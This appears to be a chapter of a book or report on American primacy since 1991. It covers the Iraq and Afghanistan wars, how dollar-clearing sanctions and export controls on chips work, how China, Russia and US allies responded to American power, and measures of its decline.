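In May 2003 the American occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of Saddam's party from public jobs. This left hundreds of thousands of men, many of them armed, without work. An insurgency had already begun among Sunni Arabs, the minority that had dominated Iraq under Saddam, and by 2006 Sunni and Shia militias were fighting a civil war. Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, which had not existed before the invasion, later became Islamic State. In June 2014 it captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, and American troops returned to help drive it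 out. The invasion was a necessary cause of the group's rise, but the war in neighbouring Syria and the Iraqi government's treatment of Sunnis also helped it recover after 2011.

Iran gained the most from the invasion. The United States had removed Iran's worst enemy, Saddam Hussein, and Shia parties that had spent years in exile in Iran came to power in Baghdad. The US Army's history of the war, published in 2019, concluded that Iran appeared to be "the only victor".

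In Afghanistan, as in Iraq, the United States overthrew the government within weeks but could not make people accept its replacement, and the failure in Afghanistan was plainer. American forces and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months in late 2001, after it refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. The United States then spent 20 years trying to build a government that could survive without American support, with about 100,000 troops there at the peak. More than 2,400 American service members and about 170,000 Afghans died, and the Costs of War project estimated the cost at $2.3 trillion. American commandos killed bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011, but the Taliban retook Kabul on 15 August 2021, before the last American troops had left.

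### Which checks failed and which worked later

Congress could have stopped the war in October 2002, but it authorised force by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. The vote came less than a month before elections, and few members had read the full intelligence estimate, which included dissenting views. Bush's chief of staff had explained the timing of the public campaign for war: "you don't introduce new products in August". Much of the press repeated the administration's claims. Sceptics at the State Department and the CIA disputed particular pieces of evidence, but nobody inside the government made Bush defend the decision itself.

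Voters had more effect, though it took years. In November 2006 Democrats won both houses of Congress, largely because of the war, and Bush announced Rumsfeld's departure the next day. He then sent about 30,000 more troops, and in May 2007 he vetoed a bill that set a timetable for withdrawal. Violence fell sharply over the next year, partly because Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda.

In 2008 the Iraqi government insisted on a fixed date for withdrawal, which Congress had been unable to impose, and Bush agreed to the end of 2011. Barack Obama, who had opposed the invasion from the start, won the presidency that November. In 2011 he offered to leave a small force behind, but Iraqi leaders would not give it the legal immunity he required, and the troops left on schedule. Congress did not repeal its 2002 authorisation for the war until December 2025.

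## Financial sanctions and the power of the dollar

While the United States was spending more than $800 billion on the Iraq war, the Treasury Department was developing financial sanctions into a major weapon that costs the government little beyond the salaries of the officials who run it. Sanctions work because firms around the world pay one another in dollars, and most of those payments pass through banks in the United States.

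### How a dollar payment passes through New York

The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a fertiliser producer in Belarus that bills a customer in Azerbaijan in dollars. Neither firm has any connection to the United States, but each firm's bank keeps a dollar account at a large American bank, known as its correspondent. The Azerbaijani bank uses JPMorgan Chase and the Belarusian bank uses Citibank. JPMorgan takes the money out of the Azerbaijani bank's account, Citibank adds it to the Belarusian bank's account, and the Belarusian bank credits the producer.

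JPMorgan then owes Citibank the money. It can pay through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs and which settles each payment separately, or through CHIPS, a system owned by large banks. CHIPS offsets the day's payments against one another, so the banks transfer only the differences. CHIPS handles roughly $1.8 trillion a day, according to Wilse-Samson's *Payments Infrastructure*.

The fertiliser never enters the United States, but the payment passes through two banks that must obey American law. If the Treasury puts the producer or its bank on its sanctions list, Citibank must freeze the money or refuse the payment. The Treasury can also make American banks close a foreign bank's correspondent accounts, which cuts off all of that bank's customers. It did this in February 2022 to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The order, as quoted by the investment firm Alhambra Partners, gave American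 banks 30 days to comply.

The link to the United States can be very thin. Abely and Anderson (2026) describe a tobacco company in Mumbai that paid $332,500 to settle a case over a shipment from India to North Korea. Washington's only basis for its claim was that the customer had paid in dollars, through intermediaries outside the United States. Some legal scholars think such cases break international law, because clearing a payment between foreigners does not by itself have a substantial effect on the United States.

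American banks miss some sanctioned payments because they see only the names on the transfer. Banking Exchange's *Billions in Iranian Funds Continue to Flow Through US Banks* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found about $9 billion of Iranian money went through American accounts in 2024, mostly hidden behind foreign companies.

### Secondary sanctions and SWIFT

Two firms can avoid New York's banks by paying in euros or Chinese renminbi. The United States counters this with secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign firms or banks for dealing with a sanctioned party even when their own country allows it. A Turkish bank that handles an Iranian oil payment in euros may break no American law, but the Treasury can still close its dollar accounts in New York. Almost any international bank earns far more from dollar business than from Iran, so it stops dealing with Iran.

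Banks often go further than the rules require, because checking customers is expensive and a mistake can be ruinous. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* describes large banks cutting off smaller ones in emerging markets for similar reasons. Iranians have had trouble importing medicine, which American sanctions exempt, because few banks would accept the payments.

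SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, runs the network on which banks send one another payment instructions. It connects more than 11,000 institutions, according to FXC Intelligence (2026), but it holds no money. Losing a correspondent account can be worse for a bank than expulsion from SWIFT, though people often describe expulsion as the ultimate sanction. Sberbank stayed on SWIFT until June 2022, months after the United States ordered American banks to close its correspondent accounts, but it could no longer use the network to move dollars through an American bank.

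SWIFT is subject to Belgian and European law, so Washington has had to pressure it from outside. In March 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the European Union banned it from serving them, while Congress was considering penalties against SWIFT. It suspended Iranian banks again in November 2018, although European governments wanted to keep trading with Iran.

### From a bank in Macau to Russia's reserves

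In September 2005 the Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern because of its North Korean accounts. The announcement alone caused a run on the bank. Macau's authorities took it over and froze about $25 million of North Korean money. The damage went beyond the frozen money, as banks elsewhere began to drop North Korean customers. North Korea stayed away from nuclear talks for about a year in protest, and tested its first bomb during that time. After it returned, it refused to shut down the Yongbyon reactor until it got the money back. Washington agreed in 2007 to release the money but struggled to return it, because commercial banks were too frightened to handle it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to send it through Russia's central bank.

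Congress applied the same threat to Iran's whole economy. A July 2010 law let the Treasury cut off foreign banks that did significant business with listed Iranian banks. A second law extended this in 2012 to payments for Iranian oil, with exceptions for countries that kept reducing their purchases.

The largest penalty fell on BNP Paribas, the biggest bank in France, an American ally. In 2014 it pleaded guilty to moving billions of dollars through the American financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients between 2004 and 2012. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions*, the bank forfeited more than $8.8 billion and paid a $140 million fine. This was more than its profit for the previous year. Bloomberg's *BNP Paribas to Pay $8.8B in Sanctions Probe Plea Deal* reported that it would also lose the right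 to clear dollars for up to a year. President François Hollande protested to Barack Obama without success.

Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies announced that they would block the reserves of Russia's central bank. Reserves are the foreign assets a central bank keeps to pay for imports and support its currency. Apart from gold, they are mostly entries in the books of foreign institutions, and a government can order those institutions not to follow the owner's instructions. The allies froze about $300 billion, nearly half of Russia's total. Washington had frozen the reserves of Iran and Afghanistan before, but never those of a major power.

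Only about $5 billion of this money was in the United States. Most of it was in Europe, mainly at Euroclear, a Brussels firm that holds securities for other institutions. Russia had cut its dollar holdings after the 2014 sanctions and moved partly into euros, so the United States could not have frozen much by itself.

### How a hub becomes a weapon

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) explains where this power comes from. A bank looking for a correspondent gains most from one that already has many connections, so newcomers keep joining the same few hubs. Firms build these networks for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it as a weapon in two ways. It can watch the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or shut an opponent out, which they call the "chokepoint effect". The Treasury used the panopticon effect after the attacks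 of September 2001, when it subpoenaed SWIFT's payment records to search for terrorist money.

To use a hub on its territory, a state also needs laws and agencies that let it act. Farrell and Newman compare finance with the internet, where American companies ran many of the hubs and intelligence agencies collected data from them, but Washington had no comparable legal means of cutting opponents off. The target must also have no alternative to the hub. Drezner's definition in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) includes this condition by referring to a bargaining advantage "in a contained system".

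The lack of a rival is not enough to explain this power, which did not appear soon after 1991. In 1982, with the Soviet Union still intact, Ronald Reagan tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Their governments told them to go ahead, and he gave up within five months. In 1996 Congress threatened foreign companies that invested in Iran or Libya or used confiscated property in Cuba. The European Union passed a law forbidding its companies to comply, and Clinton waived the most contentious penalties. When Donald Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, the Europeans revived that law, but their large companies left Iran anyway. The United States had been just as free of rivals in 1996, but by 2018 companies and their banks risked losing access to the dollar, and they had seen the United States punish BNP Paribas.

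The Soviet collapse had a less direct effect. The Soviet Union had traded mostly within its own bloc and kept many of its dollars in European banks, partly because it feared the United States would seize them. After 1991 Russia joined the dollar system and China became much more involved in it, so American sanctions could now reach both.

### Whether sanctions change policy

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott built the best-known dataset on whether sanctions work. Its 2007 edition covers 174 cases since 1914 and counts 34 per cent as at least partly successful. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target moved towards the sanctioning country's goal, and again from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a case needed at least 3 on both. Sanctions succeeded in about half of the attempts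 to win modest concessions, but in only about a fifth of the attempts to stop a military adventure.

The political scientist Robert Pape went through the 40 successes in an earlier edition, which had 115 cases, and accepted only five. In 18 of the others he found that force had decided the outcome. In eight the target had never conceded, six were trade disputes, and three were unclear. That leaves a success rate below 5 per cent. Elliott replied that sanctions often work alongside force, and that nobody had claimed they always work alone. Pape's stricter standard suits a government that hopes to avoid a war, while the original one suits a government asking whether sanctions add anything to its other measures. Both leave out most of the cases in which a threat was enough. Most of the cases also predate the threat to cut foreign banks off from the dollar, which makes Iran and Russia better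 tests of the present weapon:

| Case | Trade | Growth | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2012–15 | Oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to little more than 1 million | Deep recession in 2012 | Accepted limits on its nuclear programme |
| Iran from 2018 | Oil exports fell below 500,000 barrels a day, then recovered to about 1.5 million by 2024, mostly sold to China | Recession, then growth from 2020 | Exceeded the limits |
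| Russia from 2022 | Lost most of its European gas market and sold its oil to India and China at a discount | Shrank by a little over 1 per cent in 2022, grew by about 4 per cent in 2023 and 2024, then slowed sharply | Kept fighting in Ukraine |

Iran's concessions in 2015 are the strongest evidence that financial sanctions work. Iranians had elected a president in 2013 who promised to get the sanctions lifted, and his government then accepted limits that its predecessor had refused. But the United States had also compromised, by letting Iran keep some uranium enrichment. After 2018 the economic damage was again severe, but Trump's officials demanded far more, including an end to all enrichment and to Iran's support for armed groups. Iran also had less reason to believe that concessions would bring lasting relief, since the United States had just withdrawn the relief promised in 2015.

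In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected Russia's economy to shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. The economy did far better because the central bank raised interest rates to 20 per cent and restricted the movement of money abroad, and because the sanctions exempted payments for Russian oil and gas, which Europe still needed. High energy prices brought Russia record export earnings. After Joe Biden threatened foreign banks in December 2023 over payments for military goods, Chinese and Turkish banks began delaying or refusing Russian business. The sanctions made the war more expensive but did not persuade Vladimir Putin to withdraw.

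### Reserves, gold and other ways to pay

If other countries feared US financial sanctions, one would expect them to be moving their reserves out of dollars. The dollar's share of the world's foreign-exchange reserves was about 72 per cent in 2001. *Are Central Banks Moving Out of Dollar Assets?* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) shows a fall from 64 per cent in 2015 to 56 per cent in 2025. The latest figure, for the second quarter of 2026, is 56.7 per cent, according to *Dollar's Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (EconoTimes, 2026).

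Small changes in the dollar's share of reserves mean little. *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz, 2025) points out that a weaker dollar lowers the reported share even if no central bank sells anything. The longer decline is real, but the New York Fed's economists found that about as many countries raised their dollar share as lowered it. Between 2019 and 2023, nearly all of the fall came from four countries that did not disclose their holdings, the largest being China and Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) adds that governments have moved many of their dollars into state banks and pension funds, which the reserve figures leave out. China's state banks now hold almost as many foreign assets as its central bank.

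Gold is harder to freeze if a country keeps it in its own vaults. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024 and about 850 tonnes in 2025, according to the European Central Bank. Yicai Global's *Central Banks' Gold Purchases, Gold ETF Inflows Support Global Gold Demand* (2026) gives 675 tonnes for the first nine months of 2026. At the end of 2025, gold made up 27 per cent of official reserves and US Treasury bonds 22 per cent. Most of the rise in gold's share came from its price. At the gold price of late 2023, gold would be 16 per cent and Treasuries 26 per cent, according to the ECB's *The international role of the euro* (2026).

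Gold also pays no interest, and its price swings. Official gold purchases are a poor measure of distrust of Washington, since the biggest official buyer in 2025 was Poland, an American ally that has more to fear from Russia than from US sanctions.

China opened its own clearing system, CIPS, in 2015 to settle payments in renminbi, and its rules have allowed other currencies since February 2026. It handled the equivalent of about $25 trillion in 2025. Traffic jumped in March 2026 after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and some ships reportedly paid in renminbi to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. FXC Intelligence reports that traffic had fallen back by May to about $99 billion a day, roughly an eighteenth of what CHIPS handles. CIPS had 1,791 participating institutions that spring, and many of its payments still relied on SWIFT for messages. The renminbi accounts for less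 than 3 per cent of payments on SWIFT, compared with 51 per cent for the dollar. Beijing restricts the movement of money in and out of China, which makes foreigners reluctant to hold much renminbi.

Europe's attempt to keep some trade with Iran going despite American sanctions failed. In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany founded INSTEX so that firms could trade without sending money between Europe and Iran. A European firm buying from Iran would pay a European firm selling to Iran, and an Iranian counterpart to INSTEX would arrange matching payments between Iranian firms. But Iran was selling Europe very little once its oil was excluded, and large companies feared losing their American business even if no dollars were involved. INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical supplies in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

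### Chips and rare earths

Washington has used the same kind of power over the semiconductor supply chain. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Both depend on American software, parts or equipment. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the tools to make advanced chips. The rules also covered many chips made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan had to obey them or risk losing equipment it could not replace. The Netherlands and Japan added their own restrictions in 2023.

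The chip controls hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But Chinese buyers also smuggled chips and rented computers abroad, and Beijing put more money into its own chip industry. Some writers on AI nonetheless expect such controls to leave the United States with no close rival. American companies also lost sales. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, took a charge of $4.5 billion in 2025 when Washington stopped sales to China of a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier rules. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip in return for a quarter of the revenue.

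China has its own hub because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which go into the strong magnets in car motors and missiles. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some car factories in America and Europe soon had to stop work. In October it announced wider rules that would cover foreign products containing as little as 0.1 per cent of Chinese rare earths by value, much like the American rule on chips made abroad. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. Under a truce agreed later that month, China suspended the October rules for a year and Washington suspended an extension of its export blacklist. A country that can retaliate through its own hub can make the United States give ground, which neither Iran nor Russia had managed.

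In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers installing restricted models overseas but exempts using them through websites or apps, as well as technology that is already public. These controls give Beijing less power than rare earths do, because foreign customers can get AI models elsewhere.

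### A cheap weapon and its wear

The Treasury counted 912 sanctions designations in 2000 and 9,421 in 2021. Much of the increase reflects how little risk sanctions carry for the government imposing them. A president under pressure to respond to a coup or an invasion can impose sanctions in an afternoon without risking a soldier, and most of the harm falls on foreigners. A failed sanction is also far better than a failed war. The low risk becomes a problem mainly when it is time to lift sanctions. A politician risks almost nothing by leaving them in place, while lifting them invites accusations of weakness. A target that expects sanctions to stay whatever it does has little reason to concede.

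Jack Lew, Obama's treasury secretary, warned in 2016 that overusing sanctions would drive business away from the dollar. A decade later, financial sanctions have lost little of their general force, since most central banks and companies still find the dollar too useful to leave. They have weakened most against governments that expect to be targets, which are also the ones Washington most wants to reach. Russia now does most of its trade with China in roubles and renminbi, and Iran sells China oil through small banks and refiners with little American business to lose. Export controls on chips may lose their force sooner than financial sanctions, because building factories can give China its own chips but not foreigners' trust in its currency.

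Washington would lose more if its allies stopped cooperating, since they held most of the Russian reserves and are home to SWIFT and ASML. So far they have protested but complied. The ECB is preparing a digital euro, partly to make Europe less dependent on foreign payment companies, and could issue it in 2029.

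## How rivals and allies responded to American power

Between 1991 and 2003 the United States fought Iraq twice and Yugoslavia once, and brought three former Soviet allies into NATO, yet no group of major powers formed a military alliance against it. This was historically unusual, since Napoleonic France and Germany had each faced a coalition when they threatened to dominate Europe. Introducing a journal issue on the puzzle, Simms (2011), in *Introduction*, recalled talk of a Chinese-Russian alliance after the Kosovo war and of a European one after the invasion of Iraq. China and Russia never signed a formal alliance agreement, while the European proposal led to a meeting of France, Germany and a few neighbours that critics called the "chocolate summit".

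In *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, T. V. Paul (2005) argued that the other major powers did not form an alliance against the United States because none of them feared for their own survival. Earlier coalitions had formed because states feared conquest. The United States wanted no territory from the other major powers and gave no material help to separatists in Russia, China or India. Several of these powers also had nuclear weapons.

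### The soft-balancing debate

Paul nevertheless thought that other states were resisting by milder means, forming temporary diplomatic coalitions and using the Security Council to deny American wars the UN's approval. He expected this when a leading state's behaviour is worrying but not yet a threat to survival, when others still depend on it for trade and security, and when it cannot easily punish them. He counted Russia's opposition to the Kosovo war as an example, including its work with China at the UN and its military exercises with former Soviet republics. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, added economic pressure to these means and forecast that such soft balancing could become the basis for hard balancing if the United States kept fighting preventive wars.

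In the same issue of *International Security*, Lieber and Alexander (2005), in *Waiting for Balancing*, replied that this behaviour looked identical to ordinary diplomatic friction. They thought most countries had no reason to balance, because American policy threatened only a few governments and terrorist groups. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, argued that governments might obstruct Washington for other reasons: to make money, to deal with security problems close to home, to win votes, or because they sincerely disagreed with a policy. They pointed out that American allies had been obstructive during the Cold War too, as when France left NATO's military command in the 1960s and the main European allies refused to help in Vietnam.

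Brooks and Wohlforth argued that an act counts as balancing only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been weaker. They suggested checking whether the act shifts power or limits what the United States can do, and whether the government is willing to give up something else it values for that purpose. Speeches about a "multipolar world" are poor evidence because they require no such sacrifice.

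Russia's arms sales to China did shift military power, but Russia gave up nothing to make them. Its arms industry was producing less than a third of what it had in 1992, and in 2001 only a tenth of its defence firms had orders from their own government. Exports sustained factories and whole towns. Russia also sold India more advanced weapons than it sold China, partly because it was wary of China itself. Brooks and Wohlforth thought Moscow would have been just as keen to sell if American defence spending had fallen by two-thirds.

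Their case is strong for the seller but weaker for the buyer. They conceded that China wanted the weapons partly because of American military support for Taiwan, but said that China had wanted a stronger position there since 1949, long before unipolarity. That is true, but by the late 1990s the US Navy was the main obstacle to China getting its way over Taiwan. China was buying ships and submarines to use against that navy, which is hard balancing.

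Erik Voeten argued that the debate over responses to American power had asked too narrow a question. States can make things harder for the United States without trying to reduce its power, simply because they no longer need to stay close to it. In 1983, with the Soviet army across the border, the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, accepted American missiles that most voters wanted to postpone. In 2002, after the Soviet collapse had removed that threat, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder could campaign against the Iraq war at much less risk.

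### Layne on trying and succeeding

Layne answered the sceptics in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), admitting that he and Waltz had been wrong to expect new great powers quickly. They had overlooked the internal problems of Russia, China, Germany and Japan, and how much harder it is to balance against a state that already dominates than against one still rising. But he argued that the failure to restore the balance did not prove that nobody had tried. China, in his view, was building up its economy first so that it could afford to compete later. He also described "leash-slipping", in which allies who do not fear an American attack build their own forces so that they can act without American permission.

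His main current example was the European Union's plan, made around 2000, for a force of 60,000 troops. The plan alarmed Washington, and the defence secretary warned that NATO could become a "relic of the past". Yet European governments were cutting their defence budgets at the time. Brooks and Wohlforth read the plan as preparation for the next Balkan war, in case the United States did not take part. A government that wants independence but will not pay for it fails their second test, and by that standard there was little leash-slipping before 2025.

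Layne's point about China is better, but it is hard to test because a country that gets rich in order to compete behaves for decades like one that only wants to be rich.

### The Taiwan Strait crisis

China regards Taiwan, an island with its own elected government, as part of its territory. In May 1995 the Clinton administration reversed its policy and gave Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa to speak at Cornell University, where he had studied. According to *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War* (Gunness and Saunders 2022), Chinese leaders saw the visit as the latest of several steps towards independence and as a sign that Washington might abandon its "one-China" policy. China fired six ballistic missiles into the sea near Taiwan that July and held exercises through the autumn. In March 1996, before Taiwan's first democratic presidential election, it fired more missiles near the island's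 ports and rehearsed a landing.

American intelligence agencies agreed that China's missile tests near Taiwan were a show of force, not the start of an invasion. Clinton still sent two aircraft carriers with their escorts, because he thought that doing nothing would damage American credibility in the region. According to *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (2000), Washington and Beijing had not been so near a crisis for more than thirty years. The carriers ran little risk. Neither entered the strait, according to The National Interest's *How China Plans to Win a War Against America*, and China had no means of threatening them. Lee Teng-hui easily won Taiwan's presidential election. *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* reports that many Chinese officials and analysts concluded afterwards that the missiles had brought him votes and worried China's neighbours.

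### China's missiles, submarines and warheads

In late 1996, after that year's Taiwan Strait crisis, China ordered two Russian destroyers armed with missiles that the Soviet navy had designed to sink American carriers. It had bought four quiet Russian submarines before the crisis and ordered eight more in 2002. It also developed a ballistic missile, the DF-21D, to hit ships at sea from about 1,500 kilometres away. Satellites and long-range radar have to find the carrier, and the warhead must correct its course as it falls because the ship will have moved since launch. American commanders judged that the missile was ready for use in about 2010. Nobody outside China knows how well it would work in a war, but a carrier whose aircraft fly about 1,000 kilometres must now come within its range to fight near Taiwan.

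China's effort to keep American forces at a distance began before the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. The army had adopted its new strategy after the Gulf War, and the first submarines were already on order. The National Interest's *The Third Taiwan Strait Crisis* calls this effort a direct response to the humiliation of 1996, but the crisis more likely helped Chinese planners decide which American weapon to defeat first. The bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade three years later strengthened the case for military spending.

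China's defence budget began a long run of yearly increases of 10 per cent or more in 1989, although Global Taiwan Institute's *Reflections on 25 Years Ago* (2021) credits the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis with starting it. Inflation, which reached 24 per cent in 1994, consumed much of the early increases. Real growth became rapid only after 1996, partly because inflation slowed.

| Year | China's official defence budget (billion yuan) | China's military spending, share of output (%) | Russia's military spending, share of output (%) |
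|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 72 | about 1.7 | about 4 |
| 2008 | 418 | about 1.7 | about 3 |
| 2014 | 808 | about 1.7 | about 4 |
| 2024 | 1,670 | about 1.7 | about 7 |

The shares are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which adds spending that the official budgets leave out. By these estimates, China's military spending grew about as fast as its economy. Holding the share steady was still a choice, because most other major powers used the end of the Cold War to cut their forces, and China faced fewer threats on its land borders than it had in decades.

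China's nuclear build-up came much later. The Pentagon put its stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020, and it roughly tripled over the next four years. American missile defences are only part of the reason, and China's leaders have not explained the sudden acceleration. They may want to make an American president as cautious about fighting over Taiwan as Biden was about fighting Russia in Ukraine.

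### Russia's rearmament and its wars

In August 2008, after Georgia attacked the breakaway region of South Ossetia, Russia invaded Georgia and defeated it in five days. The United States flew Georgian soldiers home from Iraq and sent aid but did not fight. Simms thought such an invasion would have been unthinkable five years earlier and took it as a sign that American deterrence was weakening. The war also exposed Russian military weaknesses, as radios failed and Russian troops shot down some of their own aircraft.

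Russia began a drastic military reform in October 2008, and in 2010 it announced a plan to spend about 20 trillion roubles, then roughly $650 billion, on weapons by 2020. It could afford this because oil had helped its economy grow about eightfold in dollar terms between 1999 and 2008. The grievances that Putin cited for rearming, from Kosovo to NATO's enlargement, were mostly years old by then, so the timing depended more on money than on any American act.

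Russia used its new forces to seize Crimea in 2014, to rescue the Syrian government in 2015 and to invade Ukraine in 2022. For a time, the Syrian campaign again gave a small state in conflict with Washington a patron. The attacks on Ukraine are harder to describe as balancing against American power, because they brought Finland and Sweden into NATO and gave the alliance back a purpose it had been losing.

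### Russia, China, Iran and North Korea

Russia and China signed a friendship treaty in 2001 that obliges them to consult about threats but not to defend each other. Three weeks before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, they declared a friendship with "no limits". Trade between them rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $245 billion in 2024. China bought Russian oil and supplied machine tools and electronics for Russia's arms factories, while Iran sent Russia attack drones and their designs. North Korea did the most, shipping millions of artillery shells, signing a mutual defence treaty with Russia in June 2024, and sending about 11,000 soldiers that autumn to fight Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region.

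These countries differ clearly on Brooks and Wohlforth's test of what a government will give up. North Korea has lost soldiers for Russia, and Russia has stopped enforcing the UN sanctions on North Korea that it once voted for. China has given up much less. It has not openly sent Russia weapons or recognised its annexation of Crimea, and Chinese banks delayed Russian payments when Washington threatened their dollar business.

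Their help has also been unreliable when one of them is losing. Syria's government fell in December 2024 while Russia was busy in Ukraine and Iran was weakened by its conflict with Israel. Neither Russia nor China fought for Iran in 2025 or 2026. North Korea is the only country China is bound by treaty to defend. The four share an opponent, and each can weaken American pressure on the others, but so far their cooperation consists mostly of bargains between pairs of governments.

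### Why allies mostly followed

American allies had enough money and technology to become rivals, which Pentagon planners recognised in 1992 and wanted to prevent. Most allies preferred American protection. American troops and nuclear weapons guarded them against Russia, China or North Korea at much lower cost than forces of their own, and they could sell their goods in the American market. By 2014 NATO's European members and Canada were spending only about 1.4 per cent of their output on defence. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a smaller American role abroad, argues that primacy itself discouraged allies from providing for their own defence.

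Alliances also gave members a say, though Layne doubts that it mattered much, because American officials usually "consulted" allies by announcing decisions they had already made. Allies did sometimes get their way. Britain and France delayed the bombing of Bosnian Serbs for two years, and France and Germany kept Ukraine and Georgia out of NATO's membership programme in 2008. Allies could not stop the United States from invading Iraq, but they could stay out of the war without losing American protection.

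### Allied rearmament in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended weapons deliveries to Ukraine and intelligence sharing for about a week to press it into negotiations. European governments saw how quickly Washington could withdraw help that an army depended on. That month Germany exempted most defence spending from its constitutional debt limit. In June NATO's members agreed to aim to spend 5 per cent of output by 2035, with 3.5 per cent going to armed forces and the rest to related needs such as roads and cyber security. Spain said it could meet its commitments with less. Japan reached its own defence spending target of 2 per cent two years early.

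European allies also changed how they buy weapons. In May 2025 the European Union created a €150 billion fund for weapons loans. No more than 35 per cent of the cost of components in weapons bought with these loans may come from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few close partners. That September, Denmark chose a French-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot, citing price and delivery time. But replacing American equipment will take many years. The United States supplied 64 per cent of the arms imported by European NATO members between 2020 and 2024, and Britain and Belgium decided in 2025 to buy more American F-35 fighters.

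Trump wanted to acquire Greenland from Denmark, and in January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that had sent small groups of soldiers to the island. He withdrew the threat within days and said he would not use force. The dispute gave an ally cause to worry about its territory, which removed one of Paul's reasons for the lack of balancing. In March France announced that it would enlarge its nuclear arsenal and might temporarily base nuclear-capable aircraft in allied countries.

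Most of this rearmament would make sense against Russia alone, and Trump had demanded much of it. Rules that favour European factories also protect European jobs, an ordinary motive of the kind Brooks and Wohlforth would look for. But worry about depending on America is also part of the explanation, because a government worried only about Russia would buy whatever arrived soonest, from anyone. This looks like Layne's leash-slipping, finally funded, although the allies fear abandonment at least as much as domination.

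### Power, conduct or growth

Germany, Japan and most other capable states stayed under American protection, as Wohlforth expected. If American power in itself drove others to arm, many states would have started in the 1990s, when the gap was widening. China is the best case for Waltz's view that states balance against a dominant power, because it started adapting to American power soon after the Gulf War. But China was preparing for a war over Taiwan, where American power stood in the way of a goal it already had.

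American conduct did more to shape the responses than to start them, and its effects took very different lengths of time to appear:

| American action | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | China's new military strategy, 1993 | 2 years |
| Carriers sent near Taiwan, March 1996 | Order for Russian destroyers, late 1996 | Under a year |
| Carriers sent near Taiwan, March 1996 | Anti-ship ballistic missile, about 2010 | 14 years |
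| Exit from the ABM Treaty, 2002 | New Russian nuclear weapons announced, 2018 | 16 years |
| NATO's promise to Ukraine and Georgia, April 2008 | Russia's war with Georgia, August 2008 | 4 months |
| Suspension of aid to Ukraine, March 2025 | Europe's weapons fund, May 2025 | 2 months |

None of these actions was the only cause of what followed. Governments can buy existing weapons, set up a fund or attack a weak neighbour within months, but developing a new weapon takes more than a decade. Officials in Washington who saw no arms race in 1996 or 2002 were therefore looking too early.

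Economic growth best explains when rivals became dangerous. Russia had the same complaints in 1999 as in 2008, but in 1999 it could not afford to act on them. China's military budget grew about 23-fold between 1996 and 2024, though its share of the country's output did not rise noticeably. A gentler American policy over Taiwan might have changed which weapons China bought, but a China that rich would probably have built a powerful military anyway.

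## How far American primacy has eroded, and why

In 1992 China's economy, adjusted for price differences between countries, was slightly smaller than Italy's. By the same measure it is now a third larger than America's. China still cannot match American forces far from its coast, so whether primacy has ended depends partly on whether one measures economic size or military reach.

### The American lead since 2000

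| Measure | United States, 2000 | United States, latest | China, 2000 | China, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world output at market prices (%) | about 30 | about 26 | about 4 | about 17 |
| Share of world output at purchasing power (%) | 20.4 | 14.6 | 6.7 | 19.6 |
| Share of world military spending (%) | 35 to 40 | 33 | about 3 | 12 |
| Share of world manufacturing (%) | about 25 | about 17 | about 6 | about 28 |
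| Aircraft carriers | 12 | 11 | 0 | 3 |

The purchasing-power figures come from *The World in Purchasing Power Parity* (Sanyal, Arora and Sharma, 2026), which uses International Monetary Fund (IMF) data, and the recent market-price shares come from Gallup. Market prices are the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, such as oil, and purchasing power to what it can pay for at home, including soldiers and most warships. The World Bank's *ICP 2021* finds that high prices add nearly ten percentage points to North America's share of world output at market exchange rates.

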